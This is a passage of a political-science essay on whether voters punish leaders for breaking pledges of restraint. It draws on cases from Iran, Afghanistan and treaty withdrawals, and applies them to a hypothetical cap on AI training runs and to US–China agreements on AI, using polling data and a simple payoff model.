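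Trump's overall approval hardly moved. Reuters and Ipsos put it at 41 per cent just after the strikes, one point lower than the week before. People could have minded the breach without lowering that figure, because most of those who disliked the strikes already disapproved of Trump. Committed free traders in Chaudoin's experiment likewise could not turn against a leader they already opposed. Trump had also said for years that Iran must never have a nuclear weapon, and his supporters could see the strikes as keeping that promise.

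He used force again in 2026. On 3 January, American forces attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. About a third of Americans approved of the operation in a Reuters/Ipsos poll. On 28 February, the United States and Israel began a much larger attack on Iran. In the first Reuters/Ipsos poll after it began, 27 per cent approved, 43 per cent disapproved and the rest were unsure. Among Republicans, 55 per cent approved, down from the 82 per cent in CNN's poll the previous June.

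By late March, Trump's approval in the Reuters/Ipsos series had fallen to 36 per cent. Voters may have been punishing a broken promise, but American soldiers had also died and petrol prices had risen sharply, which would hurt even a president who had promised nothing. The midterm elections on 3 November 2026, the first nationwide vote since these attacks, will be just as hard to interpret. A pollster could learn more by reminding a random half of respondents of the promise before asking all of them about the president.

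### Keeping a promise to leave Afghanistan

Joe Biden promised to end the American war in Afghanistan and did so. The Trump administration had agreed with the Taliban in February 2020 that American troops would leave by May 2021. In April 2021, Biden announced that they would leave by September. The Taliban took Kabul in mid-August, and a bomb at the city's airport on 26 August killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. The last American troops left on 30 August.

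In a Pew Research Center poll taken between 23 and 29 August 2021, 54 per cent of Americans said withdrawing from Afghanistan was the right decision and 42 per cent said it was wrong, but only about a quarter thought the administration had handled it well. More than a quarter of the public must therefore have supported the decision but rated its execution no better than fair. Biden's approval in Gallup's polls fell from 49 per cent in August to 43 per cent in September and never returned to 50.

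Nomikos and Sambanis argue that voters judge a leader by whether he delivers the outcome they want, so they would expect this result. Biden's voters got the end of the war they had asked for, but the evacuation was chaotic. Covid cases and prices were also rising that summer, so we cannot attribute the whole fall in his approval to Afghanistan.

Biden also broke a smaller promise while keeping the larger one. On 18 August he told ABC News that troops would stay until every American who wanted to leave was out, but between 100 and 200 of those Americans were still there when the last aircraft left. Voters who thought he had gone back on his word could cite that, so this case doesn't isolate the effect of keeping a promise, but it does show that keeping one offers little protection when the result looks bad.

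### Leaving a treaty by its own rules

Some governments end a restraint without breaking their promise, because the treaty allows them to withdraw. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles and let either side withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001. He had campaigned on building missile defences, so withdrawing kept a promise to his voters.

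Bush's approval stood at 86 per cent in a Gallup poll that week, and his party gained seats in both houses of Congress the following November. Both results owe far more to the attacks of 11 September than to the treaty. Many Americans would not have known that they had lost anything, since surveys repeatedly found that most believed the country already had a defence against missiles. Thirty-two members of the House sued to stop the withdrawal, and a judge dismissed the case. This suggests that a popular president can leave an obscure treaty without harm, but it does not show that voters accept lawful exits in general.

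The withdrawals from the landmine ban are a better test, because the treaty was well known and the governments debated it openly. The 1997 Ottawa Convention forbids its members to use, stockpile or produce anti-personnel mines. Members can leave with six months' notice and an explanation, but the exit cannot take effect while the country is at war. Five members left in 2025, citing the threat from Russia.

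| Country | Parliament's vote to leave | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 66–14 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 107–0 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 81–1 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 157–18 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 413–15 | 20 February 2026 |

Parliamentary majorities of this size mean that few politicians saw anything to gain by defending the ban, although they don't measure public opinion directly. In Finland, the government announced its plan to leave the treaty on 1 April 2025, and local elections followed twelve days later. The Finns Party, a member of the governing coalition, lost about half its share of the vote. However, Finns had been arguing about spending cuts for months, and the Social Democrats, who came first, also supported leaving the treaty, so voters who wanted to punish the withdrawal had few parties to choose from.

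Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed what these publics thought they needed, but their governments still had a choice. Norway also borders Russia, and it stayed in the convention. The countries that left did not break their promise, because they had promised to give up mines only while they were members. Since they could not leave in the middle of a war, they had to make their case to voters before one began, when opponents had time to answer and other governments had six months to respond.

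## What this implies for pledges of restraint on AI

No leading AI power has promised its voters a limit on how capable the country's AI may become, so there is no broken promise of that kind to study. There also seems to be no experiment in which a leader keeps or breaks a pledge about AI, although a recent one may exist. There are many polls about the policy, but they provide evidence mainly about *v*, the support a leader gains by acting, and almost none about *a*, the inconsistency cost.

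### What Americans want

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, 64 per cent chose "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. An Economist/YouGov poll in May put the overall figure at 71 per cent, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten AP-NORC respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

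Many Americans still want their country to lead in AI. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Forty-three per cent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be "the world's leader" in developing AI, 34 per cent thought it somewhat important, and 22 per cent thought it mattered little or not at all. Fifty-four per cent of Republicans thought it extremely or very important, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found stronger feelings using a different scale. In its survey of 2,000 adults in March and April 2025, 72 per cent rated the importance of American leadership at six or more out of ten, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high.

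CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted between 16 and 18 September. Very few respondents wanted to stop AI completely. Respondents wanted it to slow down, but most also thought that the United States must develop it faster than China. A country with a small lead can slow down and stay ahead for long only if its rival slows down too.

Several polls have made people choose between options for AI policy. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, describe a Gallup question that set safety rules against speed. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, report questions that named China. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gave likely voters pairs of policies to choose between.

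| Source | Dates and sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | 25 April–5 May 2025, US adults | Keep rules on safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Fox News | 12–15 December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage the risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
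| Swartz | 3–7 April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules even if the lead may pass to China, or looser rules | A majority for stricter rules |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| AI Policy Institute | As above | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's | 66% to 21% |
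| AI Policy Institute | As above | A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% to 17% |

Some of these organisations have a stake in the answer. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI. Gallup ran its survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American technological leadership. Swartz's firm, Change Research, works mainly for Democratic and progressive clients. But Fox News's respondents chose caution by about four to one, and Fox News has no obvious reason to favour it.

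It is less clear what people meant by caution. Gallup did not ask which rules they wanted to keep, and few of them can have been thinking of a halt. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, respondents favoured a ban on more powerful systems over no regulation, but preferred mandatory standards to a ban by three to one. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which has campaigned for a pause since 2023, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Support might be much lower if the question also offered strict safety tests.

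So the popularity of a pause depends on the alternative, much as the popularity of a nuclear strike did. A president who dropped a pledge by abolishing a limit on AI and putting nothing in its place would be choosing the least popular option in the table, but one who announced mandatory safety tests as a replacement could claim, with some justification, to be giving voters what they had preferred all along.

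### Other countries and joint limits

Opinion outside the United States also leans toward control, although there are fewer polls on a halt. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed British adults for ControlAI, a campaign group that wants strict limits on advanced AI, and 60 per cent favoured outlawing the development of smarter-than-human AI. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation, which is a far weaker commitment than a ban.

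Americans seem fairly open to sharing control of AI with other countries. In Gallup's survey, 42 per cent wanted to develop it with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19 per cent with a few close allies, and 14 per cent alone. These answers show a preference for working with friendly countries, but a useful limit would also have to include China. Sargent and colleagues asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. Among those who chose some form of oversight, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. People who cared more about American leadership were, if anything, more likely to choose the multinational option than to choose none of the options.

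An older poll suggests that many voters would rather impose restraint than negotiate it. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,040 Americans to choose between two uses for the country's lead in AI. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reported that 50 per cent wanted to use it to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and testing, while 23 per cent wanted to build one as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. The more popular option depends on the United States being able to make China comply, and voters who learned that it couldn't might choose differently.

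### When a rival gets there first

The early research on this concerned weapons. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz ran two survey experiments on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's approval. Earlier surveys had found Americans opposed to these weapons, but had asked about them without any context. Horowitz found that people became significantly more willing to develop them when other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops.

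Gallup's survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project found a similar change nine years later. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that 39 per cent of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 per cent opposed it. When the question supposed that other nations had developed them first, 53 per cent were in favour and 32 per cent against. If the same people answered both questions, the second probably prompted them to reconsider, so Horowitz's random assignment is better evidence of cause. But Gallup's figures show that the change can be large enough to turn a plurality against these weapons into a majority in favour.

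Questions about the general pace of AI have given more mixed results. In September 2023, YouGov polled 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute and put the argument "better us than China" to them in five different ways. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported that most people rejected it each time. In 2024, America's New Majority Project, a polling group founded by the former Republican Speaker Newt Gingrich, asked the same people about AI development before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. The share who wanted Americans to develop it as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33 per cent, though half still wanted limits.

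Support for autonomous weapons also rose by 14 points in Gallup's survey, which made it the majority view. Support for developing AI as fast as possible remained a minority view because it was only 19 per cent before people heard the argument about China, whereas the public was already fairly evenly divided about the weapons. A rival's progress may therefore damage a pledge about weapons more than one about AI in general. But people would find it hard to separate the two if a general system also helped an army to fight.

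Opposition to military AI is not very deep in other countries either. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a preregistered survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and Germany, asked about six military uses that varied in deadliness and human control. It concluded that publics are "conditionally permissive". Respondents who thought AI beneficial were more supportive. Those who saw more risk in AI were also more supportive, contrary to the study's prediction, perhaps because they were thinking of an enemy's AI. If so, warnings about the dangers of AI could increase support for an arms race as well as for a pause.

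### The accord, the summits and a promise about military AI

An American limit on AI is unlikely for now. On 26 September 2026 President Trump said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and he has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. It is not clear that voters agree with him, since 67 per cent of the AP-NORC respondents disapproved of his handling of AI.

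The administration has a promise from the companies instead of a law. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred name for AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the one-page accord commits the companies to four layers of control. They will monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and then have an outside auditor and a board committee review the results. None of these commitments limits how powerful a model may be.

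The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) that the accord has no formal means of enforcement, and Trump called it "morally binding". Audience costs can do little to enforce it, because voters cannot remove a company's chief executive. If a company broke its word, the president who had vouched for it would bear any loss of support, and he could blame the company. A new body of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI early in 2027.

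Talks with China have moved a little further. At the White House on 24 September, Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). The next day the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two leaders also agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). By 16 November a planned emergency mechanism for reporting serious AI incidents was still not operating, and VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that communication relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

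Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

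This is a real pledge of restraint on AI, and a broader one than Joe Biden and Xi made in November 2024, when they agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it is weak. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the written statements after the meeting left it out, and few voters will remember a sentence from a television interview with the Treasury Secretary. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A president could let software launch a small strike and say that the operation was not "major", or approve a list of a thousand targets in a minute and say that a human had been involved.

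At present, American opinion probably gives a president some reason to keep this pledge. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults in March, and 51 per cent opposed the military's use of AI to select targets, while 36 per cent supported it. Gallup's survey found a similarly narrow majority against autonomous weapons, but that majority disappeared once other nations had them. News that China had delegated target selection to AI could well have the same effect.

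### A cap on training runs

Suppose a future president promises on television that nobody in the United States will carry out a training run above a fixed size. In a training run, thousands of chips build a model by processing huge amounts of data, and its size is the total number of calculations the chips perform. Such a cap would be precise, and an outside inspector could in principle judge whether someone had exceeded it. Wallace found that precision and a role for a third party mattered more to public support than whether an agreement was formally binding.

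Like a promise to cut emissions, a cap requires the president to act, because she has to enforce it on private companies. She can break her promise by lifting the cap or approving a government project above it, which is backing in. She can also break it by doing nothing while a company ignores the cap. That looks more like backing out of a threat, because she said she would stop such runs and then let one happen. Respondents in the 2014 experiment punished backing out more heavily, so she might lose more support by tolerating a violation than by openly changing the policy.

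The table covers open changes of policy, and all its numbers are illustrative. It takes *a* from the 2014 experiment and sets *v* at −10, on the assumption that a breach without any new reason would be unpopular in itself. Polls don't supply that figure, because they measure how many people favour a cap, not how much support a president would lose by lifting it. For a rival's breach, the table raises *v* by 14 points, the size of the change in the two surveys that mentioned other countries. A treaty lowers *v* by 5 points, as in the earlier example about war. The last column shows what remains if the 2021 replication is right and voters don't punish the inconsistency.

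| Situation when the president considers lifting the cap | *a* | *v* | Reward for keeping it (*a* − *v*) | Reward if *a* is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed since the promise | 12 | −10 | 22 | 10 |
| Nothing has changed, and the cap is also in a treaty | 12 | −15 | 27 | 15 |
| She would replace the cap with mandatory safety tests | 12 | +5 | 7 | −5 |
| China has exceeded the cap, and her promise was unconditional | 12 | +4 | 8 | −4 |
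| China has exceeded the cap, and her promise depended on China's restraint | 0 | +4 | −4 | −4 |

Before China's breach, voters' policy preferences and their dislike of broken promises both favor keeping the cap. The president would lose a good deal of support by lifting it even if voters didn't care about consistency. China's breach removes most of the political benefit of keeping the cap. If the promise was conditional, keeping the cap instead loses the president a little support, because voters no longer see lifting it as breaking a promise and somewhat more of them want the larger model.

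A treaty makes breaking the cap more unpopular in quiet times, but it also makes the promise conditional on China's compliance. After a Chinese breach, the reward for keeping the cap would be between −4 and 1 points, depending on whether voters still gave the treaty any weight. Keeping an unconditional promise made in a speech would still be worth 8 points. On these figures, a president would have more reason to keep the cap after China cheats if the promise had been made in such a speech rather than a treaty, though few presidents would dare to make one.

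### An accusation and a secret project

The president may accuse China of exceeding the cap when nobody can check. Suppose that her promise was conditional and that a share *p* of voters believe her. The believers react as they would to a proven breach, and the rest react as though nothing had changed. The reward for keeping the cap is then

22 × (1 − *p*) − 4 × *p* = 22 − 26*p*

If half the public believes her, keeping the cap still gives her 9 points more support than lifting it. Lifting it gains her support only if more than about 85 per cent believe her, or 71 per cent if *a* is zero. Americans seldom agree that much about anything a president claims.

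A leader also weighs *g*, her gains from acting other than public approval, which with AI could include a military or economic advantage. If she values that advantage as much as 10 points of approval, she will lift the cap once 46 per cent believe her. In the New Majority poll, only 4 per cent of Americans had a great deal of trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply. In Pew's survey, 36 per cent thought China was already more advanced in AI and 12 per cent thought the United States was, while a third were not sure. Many Americans would therefore be ready to believe a president who said China had pulled ahead by cheating, even if the evidence was thin.

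The president could also break the cap secretly, which is most tempting while the cap is popular. In the example, an open breach with no excuse would lose her 22 points. If being caught deceiving voters would lose her another 15, as in the earlier example, she would do better to hide the project whenever the chance of discovery was below 22/37, or about 59 per cent. The threshold in the earlier example was 40 per cent.

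Her chances are hard to estimate. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a town, and satellites can see its cooling equipment but not whether the chips inside are training one enormous model or answering millions of customers' questions. A company that wanted to sell the model would soon reveal it, but a government laboratory could use one privately for months. Many engineers would have to know, though, and any of them could talk to a reporter. Such a leak is much less likely to expose a breach in China, where the press is not free to publish the story. An American president could therefore expect her own breach to come out sooner than her rival's, and might give that as a reason for refusing the cap.

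### Why such a pledge might hold

Voters in both parties already lean toward caution, so a pledge to cap AI would not have to rely on their dislike of inconsistency, as the promise in the 2014 experiment did. Swartz found that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, even when told it might mean giving up the lead to China. Change Research found similar results a year earlier, in a March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters. A majority of those voters also supported keeping the American lead and slowing China down, so indifference to the race does not explain their caution.

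Fear of AI could also reduce what a leader expects to gain by breaking the pledge. Unlike a nuclear strike on an enemy's city, an uncontrolled AI system endangers the country that builds it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues on these grounds that states could agree to a moratorium out of self-interest, because the perceived harm from uncontrolled AI is rising. A president who believed this would be frightened by a Chinese breach but would have no reason to copy it. Many voters may reason the same way. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that it can be controlled.

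The pledge would also reach many people who have not made up their minds. The most common answer to Sargent and colleagues' question about who should run advanced AI was "none of the above", which they treat as having no opinion. In Chaudoin's trade experiment, people without an opinion were the ones a broken agreement could sway. The opposition would have a reason to tell them about a breach, because about four in ten Americans trust neither party on AI, according to the AP-NORC poll. A party that exposed a secret project or defended a popular limit could win over some of those Americans.

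A hawkish president might find the cap especially easy to keep. Republicans worry more than other voters about losing the lead, and they would more readily believe that restraint was safe if they heard it from a president of their own party with a record of confronting China. Trump's refusal to slow down would make him more persuasive if he ever changed his mind.

### Why it might fail

All these attitudes come from a period when no rival has visibly overtaken the United States, but the pledge would matter most after one had. Voters who endorse human control of AI in a poll could accept a crash programme once their side seemed to be losing, much as many Americans in the nuclear surveys seemed to set aside their objection to attacking civilians. They might accept it even more readily if a president had already ordered it.

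A breach would also be hard for voters to see, and a leader could easily describe it as something else. Voters know what it means to send troops into a country, but few could say what happens when a training run exceeds a limit on calculations. A company could split one large run into several smaller ones, or improve a model after training using methods the cap did not cover. The president could raise the limit by a tenth each year and describe the increases as maintenance. As with the American deployment in Syria, each step might provoke less than the full penalty.

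If Nomikos and Sambanis are right about voters, a president who kept the cap while China gained an important advantage would look foolish, and keeping her word would do little to help her. Her opponents could point to the Chinese model. If the cap had prevented a disaster, she would get no credit, because nobody would know it had been coming.

The most serious difficulty is that Xi faces no election, so an American president cannot count on Chinese voters to hold him to his promise. She would be reckless to promise restraint whatever China did, and since Americans still want to stay ahead, a conditional promise is probably the only kind they would accept. But the condition also gives the president an excuse to abandon restraint, because she can accuse China of breaking its promise. Voters cannot check that accusation, they already distrust China, and most of them do not understand the technology.

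This second case looks stronger for a cap without inspection. Public opinion could probably hold a president to such a pledge against ordinary pressures, such as lobbying by a company that wants to train a bigger model. It would be much less reliable after a plausible report that China was ahead, which could appear within months of the pledge.
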